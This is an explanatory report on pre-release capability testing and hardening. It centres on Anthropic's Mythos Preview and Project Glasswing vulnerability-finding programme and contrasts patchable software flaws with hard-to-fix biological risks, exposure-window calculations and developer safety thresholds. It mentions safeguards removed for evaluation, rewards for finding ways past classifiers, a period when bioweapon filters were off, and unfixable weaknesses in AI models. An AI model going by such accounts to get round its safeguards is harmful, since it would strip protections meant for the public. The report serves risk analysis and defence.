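# Pre-release testing and hardening for AI risks that cannot be patched

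## How testing and hardening before release works

Pre-release testing and hardening is a way to manage the dangers of a powerful AI model before its wide release. The developer tests what the model can do, works out which of its abilities would help an attacker, and gives defenders time to fix the weaknesses an attacker would target. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried this on a large scale for software flaws, with a model named Claude Mythos Preview. The method suits software because many software flaws are a *patchable risk*, meaning that people can find and fix them and persuade most users to install the fix before most attackers can exploit them. Biological misuse, such as using a model to help make a dangerous pathogen, is harder to handle this way because nobody can update human bodies or public health systems in a few weeks.

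The sequence begins with a *capability evaluation*, a test of what the model can do. A *safeguard* is any measure that limits harmful use, such as trained refusals, input and output filters, or account monitoring. Testers usually remove some safeguards before the evaluation to learn the most that a determined attacker could get if the safeguards failed. They look for *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. A model that repeats what any search engine would find gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

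A good evaluation also identifies who is in danger. If a model can break into mail servers, the people who maintain mail servers need to know, and the developer can give them early access to the model or its findings. This allows time for *hardening*, which means strengthening defences against a capability before it becomes widely available. The developer improves the model's safeguards, and the maintainers repair their software. The developer then widens access in stages, to more organisations and eventually to the public, and keeps restrictions on the most dangerous functions.

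The success of pre-release hardening depends largely on timing. The *head start* is the time between defenders learning of a capability and potential attackers getting it. The *exposure window* is the time when attackers have the capability but adequate defences are not yet in place. If defenders get an eight-month head start and need ten months to make their repairs, the exposure window lasts two months. The developer only partly controls the length of this window, because a rival may release a comparable model at any time, with weaker safeguards or none.

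### The precedent in software

Security researchers had a procedure of this kind, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, long before AI models could do their work. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow, and an *exploit* is a working method of using it. A researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the vendor privately, the vendor writes a repair (a *patch*), and the researcher publishes the details later. This is a compromise between publishing at once, which would inform attackers and owners on the same day, and staying silent, which would leave the flaw in place for the next person to find.

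A deadline keeps the vendor from delaying action on the report. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026), Anthropic's policy through 2026 gave vendors 90 days before publication. Once a patch was out, Anthropic waited another 45 days before releasing full technical details, since a patch protects only those who install it. For flaws that attackers were already using, the whole period was seven days.

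Testing and hardening a model before release extend the same bargain from a single flaw to a model's ability to find flaws. An ordinary finder has one flaw to report to one vendor, but a developer whose model is good at finding flaws has an unknown number to report, spread over thousands of products. The most useful thing the developer can share is the model itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

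Fortune (2026) revealed the existence of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March, quoting a draft blog post that Anthropic had made public by mistake. The draft warned of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April 2026, along with its decision not to make it generally available.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page of the programme through which selected defenders would get the model, gives the reasons. Over a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of *zero-day* vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model had found nearly all of them, and written many of the exploits, without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27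 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers of all three had patched these flaws before the announcement.

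Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have similar models, and that it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. So it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Open-source software is code that anyone may read and reuse, and volunteers maintain much of it. At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed this rule in May to let them share findings and tools with regulators, maintainers and the public, within the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

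Anthropic reported the first results on 22 May, in its initial update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Anthropic model. These are mostly the partners' own counts, and Anthropic, which published them, has a commercial interest in the results. Some outside testing provides supporting evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

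On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) puts the new total at roughly 200. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, which would limit the partners' head start to that period.

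Anthropic then widened access by making a related model, Claude Fable 5, broadly available while blocking cybersecurity work that could serve attack as well as defence. In August, it began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Those customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model for an exploit. By October, the company had set up three tiers of access for security professionals, and it vets members of the least restricted tier together with the US government, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

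### Finding outruns fixing

Outsiders can hardly tell how much this work repaired in the partners' own products. The October figures that CNA reported put the partners' discoveries between April and July at 129,000 or more verified vulnerabilities, but the survey behind them reached only some partners and did not count repairs. Anyone can follow the work on open-source software, because Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities it has found, reported and seen patched there. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May totals to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

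| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The two columns do not match perfectly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found in the autumn that many of its reports were duplicates and stopped counting them. Still, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws they knew about, and Anthropic had not yet reported most of its candidates to anyone. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, but Anthropic notes that users may not have installed it.

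People are the bottleneck. To vet a finding, Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces the flaw, judges its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report. Of the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May, 1,129 went out unvetted at the maintainers' request, which left the checking to them. Either way, the maintainers then had to design a fix. In May Anthropic said a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That pace is hard to sustain when bugs arrive by the hundred, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic also attributed the low count of patches at that stage to the 90-day period having barely begun and to some maintainers patching without announcing it. The timing explanation was fair in May, but by November it no longer covered the spring's reports, and Anthropic still had not published some serious ones that had passed their deadline.

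In June, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to take its data on trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, the head start was partly illusory, because attackers could already get comparable help elsewhere. Anthropic accepts that many publicly available models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at turning flaws into exploits.

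The most detailed criticism comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. Garrity went through the ledger behind Anthropic's dashboard and found only 217 entries marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September, while the total of candidate flaws had grown by nearly 12,000. It is unclear why his count is so far below Anthropic's 629, but on either figure most of the reported flaws were still open. Garrity also observed that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities he could credit to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. That inference is weaker, because attacks would also be rare if defenders had fixed the flaws first or if attackers did not yet have a model of this class.

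The quality of the findings is also disputed. Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability. VulnCheck links these reports to OSS Scanner, a newer Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers who ask for them and leaves the checking to them, so the two rates do not measure the same thing. The 94.2% also includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, so it overstates how many findings give volunteer maintainers a new problem worth their time.

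Releasing a patch can temporarily increase the danger. Jim Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, pointed out in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a new patch gives an attacker "a complete blueprint" for an exploit. Anyone slow to install the patch is then worse off than before. The flaws Anthropic reports privately may also be staying secret for less time. Help Net Security reported that the company now sees different models find the same bugs more often, and that from January 2027 it will publish serious vulnerabilities 30 days after reporting them, down from 90. Keeping a flaw secret gives defenders less time to fix it if another model is likely to find it soon.

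Anthropic replies that defenders are still better off than they would have been. It argues that comparable models are coming whatever it does, so the realistic alternative to partial repair is no repair before attackers arrive. This argument is strongest for organisations that own the code they are fixing. Mozilla patched all 271 of its Firefox flaws. Business customers using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, according to Anthropic, because they didn't have to find an outside maintainer, persuade them to act and wait for the fix. Volunteer projects made far fewer fixes in the same months, though their flaws were just as real. The value of a head start seems to depend mostly on how much the recipient can repair.

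Defenders can also spend the time on measures that don't depend on finding specific flaws. Multi-factor login, safer default settings and thorough logs limit the damage from an attack even if a patch doesn't arrive in time. Defenders can also reduce the amount of code that a stranger can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a case in OpenSSH, a program for secure remote access, in which anyone could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before logging in, even though the feature it supported was off by default. The maintainers' fix was part of a release that put about 20% of the code out of reach of users who had not logged in, which made any undiscovered flaws in that code much harder to attack.

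Anthropic's new 30-day deadline has exceptions for critical infrastructure, where fixes are hard to deploy, and for flaws that nobody can fix without rewriting a shared internet standard. In those cases, Anthropic will agree on a timetable with the vendor.

In June Anthropic predicted that other capabilities would raise the same problem as cybersecurity, and biology is the obvious candidate. If tests showed that an unreleased model gave real help to someone trying to make a dangerous pathogen, the developer could hold the model back and privately warn health agencies, vaccine makers and the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Those groups might have the same 6 to 12 months that Anthropic expected software defenders to have, which raises the question of how they would use the time.

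## Judging how quickly a risk can be fixed

How much those months would be worth depends on what the defenders have to repair. A software maintainer with a list of flaws can start work the same afternoon. A health agency that hears a model can help people make pathogens has no such list, and it cannot rewrite the thing it is protecting. Five questions help to separate the risks that a head start can remove from those it can only reduce:

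1. Can defenders find the weakness before an attacker uses it?
2. Can they repair it?
3. How quickly does the repair reach everyone at risk?
4. Does the harm spread by itself?
5. Can people learn from a first failure and do better the next time?

An ordinary flaw in a web browser meets every criterion for a patchable risk, while a new pandemic pathogen fails nearly all of them. Most other risks fall somewhere between the two, and the same risk can look patchable by one criterion and unpatchable by another.

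### Finding, repairing and distributing

Better tools for finding software flaws help attackers first and defenders later, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence and security website. When both sides have little skill, the defender has missed most of the flaws an attacker finds. If both sides keep improving, the defender eventually finds every flaw that anyone could find, leaving nothing to exploit. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, the research paper behind the argument, calls this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

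Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal skill. If each finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can expect to hold about 9 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each finds half, then falls to 9 at 90% and about 1 at 99%. A model that raises both sides from 10% to 50% therefore makes the program less secure, and further improvement in the model makes it more secure again.

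The example assumes that the defender repairs everything it finds, which the volunteer maintainers who received Anthropic's reports could not do. It also assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers keep adding new code, and much old code has never been thoroughly checked. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned of a "critical transition period" for this reason. Developers can use AI to check new code before release, but they still have to check all the code already in use, which attackers can search in the meantime.

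Nobody has a comparable inventory of weaknesses for the human body. Scientists know of more than 1,500 pathogens that infect people, and an attacker might alter one of them. *Lessons from Cybersecurity for Biological AI Safety and Regulation* points out that checking a sample or an order against a list of known dangers works badly against something new. Searching for weaknesses is also dangerous, because a biologist who discovers a new way past the immune system has learned something useful to attackers and, unlike a software maintainer who finds a flaw, may have no way to remove the weakness.

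Software security and medicine differ most in how easily they can fix a vulnerability. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) observes that programmers often fix one with a small change to the code. The blog Noahpinion argues that people don't understand the human body well enough, and can't alter it freely enough, to secure it in the same way. A vaccine is the closest thing medicine has to a patch, but it usually protects against only one pathogen or a few close relatives.

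A repair also has to reach the people who need it. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), users take anywhere from a few days to several months to apply a released software patch, and in the worst cases years. Such delays are less tolerable than they used to be. A vendor's public notice of a flaw usually leaves out the technical details, partly to make an attacker's work harder. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will make it much quicker to turn such a notice into a working exploit, and quicker to find unpatched machines.

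Vaccines take longer to distribute than software patches, even when everyone involved works diligently. Scientists have to test a vaccine, regulators have to approve it, and factories have to make a physical dose for every person. Somebody then has to deliver each dose, and the recipient has to agree to take it. A software company can send the same patch to a billion devices at almost no extra cost.

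### Spread and second chances

The damage from most software attacks stays with the organisations that the attacker reaches. Computer worms are an exception because they copy themselves from machine to machine. Early worms did billions of dollars' worth of damage, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. But a worm cannot enter a machine once the flaw it uses is patched, and the owner of an infected machine can disconnect it, wipe it and restore the data from a backup. Doctors can isolate a patient with an infectious disease, but they cannot restore the patient to an earlier state in the same way.

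Some biological harm doesn't spread either. Anthrax rarely passes from one person to another, so an attack with it would affect a limited group of people, and doctors could concentrate on treating them. A contagious pathogen is much harder to deal with because the number of people who need protection grows while the defenders are still working.

People have made most technologies safer by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* notes that nobody can responsibly do this with a technology whose first failure might be catastrophic. The internet's defences developed by trial and error. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a period when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines, and credit later improvements to better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, better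 patching, and payments to people who reported flaws. The losses were large, but society could absorb them. Natural outbreaks give public health agencies some similar practice, but not against an opponent who has studied their previous responses.

### The case for limiting access

*The Economist* drew the contrast between the two fields in a leader (an unsigned editorial) of 7 May 2026. People can fix software quickly but cannot do the same for human biology, it argued, and so access has to be limited. The reasoning is easier to check with the intermediate steps written out:

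1. Advanced models can help attackers exploit weaknesses in software and in human biology.
2. Defenders who learn of the software weaknesses first can repair them, and distribute the repairs, before most attackers are ready.
3. Nobody can repair the human body at that speed.
4. A head start that makes it reasonable to release a model with strong hacking abilities therefore doesn't make it reasonable to release one with equally strong biological abilities.
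5. If defenders cannot remove the weakness, the remaining option is to keep the capability away from attackers, which means limiting access to the model.

Software flaws can be fixed quickly in a product like Firefox, but many open-source projects fell behind on fixing the flaws Anthropic reported to them. If slow repair is a reason to limit access to a model, that reason also applies in parts of cybersecurity. Testing is still needed to determine whether a particular model gives attackers real help.

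The claim about the body is better supported. Noahpinion makes the same claim independently: "Our bodies will never be fortresses". But the blog recommends far more than limits on AI models. It also proposes monitoring laboratory equipment and orders for synthetic DNA, watching air and water for pathogens, sterilising indoor air, and setting up teams that can develop treatments quickly. Most of these measures would protect people without changing their bodies.

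The main weakness in the argument is that a person who gets help from a model still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill before anyone falls ill. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments can put obstacles at each of these stages now. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three kinds of response once a capability has spread. *Avoidance* prevents the dangerous use, *defence* blocks or reduces the initial harm, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards. For a pathogen, a DNA supplier might refuse an order, clean air might prevent an infection, and a drug might save a patient. All three reduce the harm even though the body remains vulnerable.

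Limits on access also don't last. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models at the time and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of reproducing a particular ability falls quickly after someone first achieves it. A government trying to hold back a fixed ability therefore has to watch more people and more computers every year. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions can delay the spread of an ability by a few months at most.

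None of them objects to a short delay with a purpose. Toner favours targeted efforts to delay when a dangerous ability becomes widely available, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. But if restrictions last for months and their alternative, stronger public defences, takes years, there is still a gap. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government has a poor record of paying for such defences. *The Economist*'s premises support limiting access for as long as the limits hold, but they don't show that limits alone will be enough.

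### RAND's five asymmetries

*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, identifies five asymmetries between attack and defence in biology and concludes that four of them favour the attacker. Two summaries of the paper, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), from Stephen Turner's blog, and Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, describe the same asymmetries. The table lists them beside their nearest equivalents in software, which are not part of RAND's list.

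| Asymmetry | Favours | In biology | Nearest equivalent in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Attacker | A pathogen multiplies while a vaccine is still in testing or production | A worm also multiplies, but a patch can travel just as fast |
| Cost | Attacker | One vial is far cheaper than billions of vaccine doses | One exploit is cheaper than securing every system, but copies of a patch cost almost nothing |
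| Range of threats | Attacker | The attacker picks one pathogen, and the defender must prepare for all of them | The attacker picks one flaw out of many |
| Tolerance for failure | Attacker | The attacker can try again, but one success could start a pandemic | The attacker can try again, but the victim can usually recover |
| Access to knowledge and materials | Defender | Governments and companies have more money and can work openly | Owners know their own systems and may get new models first |

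Attackers in cybersecurity also have many of these advantages. They can choose their target, spend less than the defender and keep trying. So a list of the attacker's advantages doesn't by itself show that a risk is unpatchable. The important differences are in how cheaply people can copy the defence and how well they can recover when it fails. Software does well on both, at least for systems that somebody maintains.

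The defender's one advantage in biology is that an attacker working in secret has few colleagues to ask and little money for mistakes. This is also the asymmetry most directly at risk from AI, because a model that answers technical questions at any hour could make up for some of the attacker's isolation. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* warns that the advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use. Defenders can use the same models, but Moulange argues that a tool equally useful to both sides still leaves the attacker ahead where the other four asymmetries apply. His example is protein design, which can improve a vaccine or a pathogen about equally well, but the vaccine needs factories and clinics to reach people, while the pathogen spreads without them.

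Two of the asymmetries look less one-sided on closer inspection. An attacker can keep trying only until caught, and each attempt leaves evidence. Moulange thinks that tools for detecting engineered organisms and tracing them to a particular laboratory clearly favour the defender, because potential attackers have more reason to hold back if they expect governments to identify them. The comparison of costs can also mislead. Billions of vaccine doses cost more than a vial of pathogen, but governments have far more money than terrorists and can outspend them if they decide the protection is worth it.

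The Course Correct makes the more basic objection that there is no single balance between attack and defence. The balance is the ratio of what an attack costs the attacker to what it costs the defender to prevent it, and it differs with every attacker, target and goal. For example, a state with a contagious weapon may hold back because the disease could return to its own population. If its neighbour builds barriers that also stop infections from crossing the border, that fear disappears and the neighbour is in more danger than before. A lone terrorist who doesn't care about the consequences never had that fear. RAND's asymmetries are a good guide to biology in general, but someone judging a release has to ask which attackers the model would help and what it would let them do that they can't do already.

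### Hard cases

Some weaknesses in computing are nearly as hard to repair as those in biology. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors. To run faster, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts running them. When it guesses wrong, it discards the results, but the work leaves traces that an attacker can use to extract secret data. Sinha and colleagues report that security specialists consider Spectre unpatchable in general, although they can block particular attacks.

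The Border Gateway Protocol is the set of rules that the internet's networks use to exchange information about where to send traffic. Its designers relied on networks to announce routes accurately, so a network can announce a route to addresses that belong to someone else and receive their traffic. In principle, the networks could fix this by all switching to a secure protocol, but so much depends on the existing one that Sinha and colleagues call it "too entrenched to replace".

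Old embedded devices, the small computers inside industrial pumps, medical scanners and electricity meters, have a more ordinary version of the same problem. A flaw may be known and its fix simple to write, but the fix may never be installed because the manufacturer has gone out of business, the device cannot receive updates, or the owner cannot switch it off for long enough. Anthropic makes exceptions to its 30-day deadline, acknowledging that some software takes much longer to fix.

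The industry manages such weaknesses without removing them. Sinha and colleagues describe patching known attacks, adding safeguards that make attacks harder to carry out, and layering defences so that a single failure does not let an attack succeed. Similarly, public health has not removed people's susceptibility to respiratory viruses, but vaccines, ventilation and sick leave all reduce the damage. Because a complete fix may never come, a developer should judge a release by how much these other defences reduce the harm.

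AI models are also hard to patch. Researchers have known for over a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a model misidentify what it shows, and Sinha and colleagues say there has been little progress in preventing this. Many other well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix. A developer that plans to contain a biological risk by strengthening the model's safeguards may therefore be relying on defenses that, like the biological systems they protect, cannot be patched.

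Some biological defences, however, are software. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use programs to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, and they can add new sequences to it much as an antivirus company adds a new virus. Developers can similarly update programs that look for unusual pathogens in sewage samples or judge whether someone has engineered a genome. If an evaluation shows that a model can help people get around one of these programs, coordinated disclosure works with few changes. Distribution is still a problem, because an attacker can look for a supplier that hasn't installed the update or doesn't screen its orders at all.

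Coller, in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, recalls that in 2020 scientists designed a candidate COVID-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. The first doses didn't reach the public until most of a year later. The digital part of the work, designing the vaccine, was quick, and nearly all the delay came from testing, making and distributing it. Even if better AI shortened the design stage to an hour, it would therefore save only a few days.

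So whether a risk can be patched depends on the particular weakness and the people responsible for it, and a developer that asks only whether the risk is "cyber" or "bio" will sometimes get the wrong answer. The contrast in *The Economist* still holds for the worst cases. A failure of Spectre's defences can expose many secrets, but it can't replicate inside people and spread between them as a pathogen can.

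### Calculating the exposure window

A simple formula connects the speed of repair to the length of the head start. If T is the time defenders need to put an adequate defence in place, counted from the day they learn of the capability, and H is the head start, then the exposure window E is:

E = max(0, T − H)

The "max" means E is zero, not negative, if the defence is ready early. The table applies the formula to a head start of 30 days, as an illustration and not a forecast. The 14 days for writing a software fix are Anthropic's average for serious bugs, and the installation times are assumptions. The 100 days are an international target, endorsed by the G7, for having a vaccine ready after scientists identify a pathogen with pandemic potential. The 330 days are roughly the 11 months it took to get the first authorised COVID-19 vaccines.

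| Defence | T (days) | H (days) | E (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fix: 14 days to write, 14 to install | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| Software fix: 14 days to write, 90 to install | 104 | 30 | 74 |
| Vaccine that meets the 100-day target | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Vaccine at the speed of COVID-19 | 330 | 30 | 300 |

On these numbers, a hospital that takes three months to install a patch is exposed for slightly longer than a population waiting for a 100-day vaccine. That seems wrong for two reasons.

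One limitation of the formula is that E measures time, not harm. A hospital may go unpatched for 74 days without being attacked, while a contagious disease keeps spreading once an outbreak starts. If cases doubled every week, a single case would become more than 16,000 in 100 days. The formula also treats a defence as either absent or adequate, although protection builds up gradually. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine did not protect people still waiting for a dose, so 330 days is an optimistic estimate of T.

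The more serious problem is that the vaccine rows subtract a head start that vaccine makers could not have used. The formula counts T from the day defenders learn of the capability. But defenders typically learn from an evaluation only that a model could help someone make a pathogen, not which one. Vaccine makers usually cannot begin until they have the pathogen or its genetic sequence, and with an unfamiliar pathogen that means after the attack. With a head start of 180 days, the formula would give an exposure window of zero for a 100-day vaccine, even though nobody would have started work on the vaccine by the day of the attack.

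It helps to divide T into two parts. Let P be the time needed for preparations that can begin at once, and R the time needed for the response that must wait until scientists have identified the pathogen. If attackers strike as soon as they have the capability, and scientists identify the pathogen immediately, the exposure window becomes:

E = max(0, P − H) + R

Suppose the preparations take 180 days and the response takes 100. A 30-day head start leaves an exposure window of 250 days, while a head start of either 180 days or a year leaves one of 100 days. Once the preparations are complete, extra time helps only if defenders use it to speed up the response.

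Assuming immediate identification is also optimistic. Coller points out that the 100-day target assumes a natural outbreak, which begins among animals in a particular place and may give some warning. With a designed pathogen, the first sign might be sick people, perhaps in several countries at once. Every day the disease spreads unnoticed adds to the window.

A head start on an unknown pathogen is therefore useful only for defences that work against many pathogens. Stocks of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, systems for detecting outbreaks, and drugs that act against whole families of viruses can all be in place before an attack. Other defences shorten the response. During the pandemic, the US government's Operation Warp Speed bought manufacturing capacity before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and Coller wants Congress to fund a permanent version that could stand idle for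 decades. Such a programme could have the factories and trial procedures ready, though it couldn't make the vaccine in advance.

Defenders can also lengthen the head start, which Toner calls the "adaptation buffer". In her view, developers and governments can do this by delaying attackers' access to the capability or by predicting the capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. When OpenAI described its Deep Research tool as close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, she thought it was already clear that the time for preparing had begun. A health agency that waits for a finished model to fail a safety test loses the preparation time that such an early warning gives it. Moulange adds that early access to a model is of little use if government computers cannot run it or nobody has asked vaccine developers what they need.

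Vaccine makers could do much of their work in advance, rather than wait, if AI-designed viruses resemble known ones. A bioengineering researcher argues in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that current AI tools can help moderately skilled people change existing viruses but cannot invent entirely new ones. On this view, near-term threats resemble those health agencies already study, and the most important defence is the ability to deal with pandemics of known viruses. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist quoted in Noahpinion, expects vaccine makers to lose this advantage if design models become good enough to produce many variants that escape immunity, though he says no such model exists yet.

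The two views call for different uses of the same months. If a model mainly helps people make a few known pathogens, the developer can privately tell health agencies which ones, and the agencies can check their stocks and start work on any missing vaccines. If it helps with pathogens in general, a list would be of little use, and the time is better spent on air, equipment and factories. An evaluation that reports only that a model is "dangerous in biology" doesn't give health agencies enough information to choose between these responses.

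## Deciding what level of capability is too dangerous

Evaluators can report that a model helps people make pathogens, but somebody still has to decide how much help is too much. Most large AI developers have described how they intend to decide in documents called *safety frameworks*. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most of the commitments in these frameworks are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law.

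### From a test result to a release

The decision usually has four steps. The developer sets a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which it says a model needs stronger protection. If tests suggest that a model has reached the threshold, the developer adds the safeguards it has promised for that level. Its staff then estimate the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after accounting for the safeguards and other defences. Finally, someone with the authority to decide approves or refuses the release.

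Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company applies a package of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon. The package includes classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it must estimate the remaining risk from each threat and explain why the benefits justify it.

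Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and make the final decision on deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve only if the case for deployment relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards and top management decides. At both companies, the people who approve a release are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

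An estimate of residual risk also depends on whether the safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic left its biological classifiers off for exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict.

### Thresholds for biology and for hacking

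Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development if it reaches Critical. OpenAI first published this version of its framework in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) still described it in May as "the foundation" of its approach. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and the table uses the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

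| Developer | Biology, lower threshold | Biology, higher threshold | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: the model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing a novel weapon now requires | No threshold |
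| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without people | High: the model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them. Critical: it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself |
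| Google DeepMind | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic and OpenAI both distinguish between helping a beginner do something that experts can already do and helping an expert do something new. In its notes to CB-2, Anthropic describes the second case as a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes using the model to build a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The model replaces a type of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world.

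Both companies also fix the date of the comparison. Anthropic asks what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a developer could compare each model with the one released a few months earlier, find only a small improvement every time, and never conclude that a model had reached the threshold.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic removed references to cyber operations when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic gave no reason, but they suggest it may have come to think such attacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. That decision therefore didn't depend on any threshold in the company's policy.

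None of the three companies sets a lower threshold for a risk when the underlying weakness is slow to repair. OpenAI comes closest to considering this. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists five conditions for tracking a risk, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a risk has to meet all five. One condition is that the harm would be instantaneous or irremediable, but OpenAI uses it only to choose which risks to track. Biology and cybersecurity both qualify, and the company then treats a High finding in either field in much the same way.

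Anthropic makes one promise for CB-2 that resembles giving defenders a head start. It will identify the most worrying ways of making a novel weapon, work out policies for detecting and responding to them early, and share these with policymakers.

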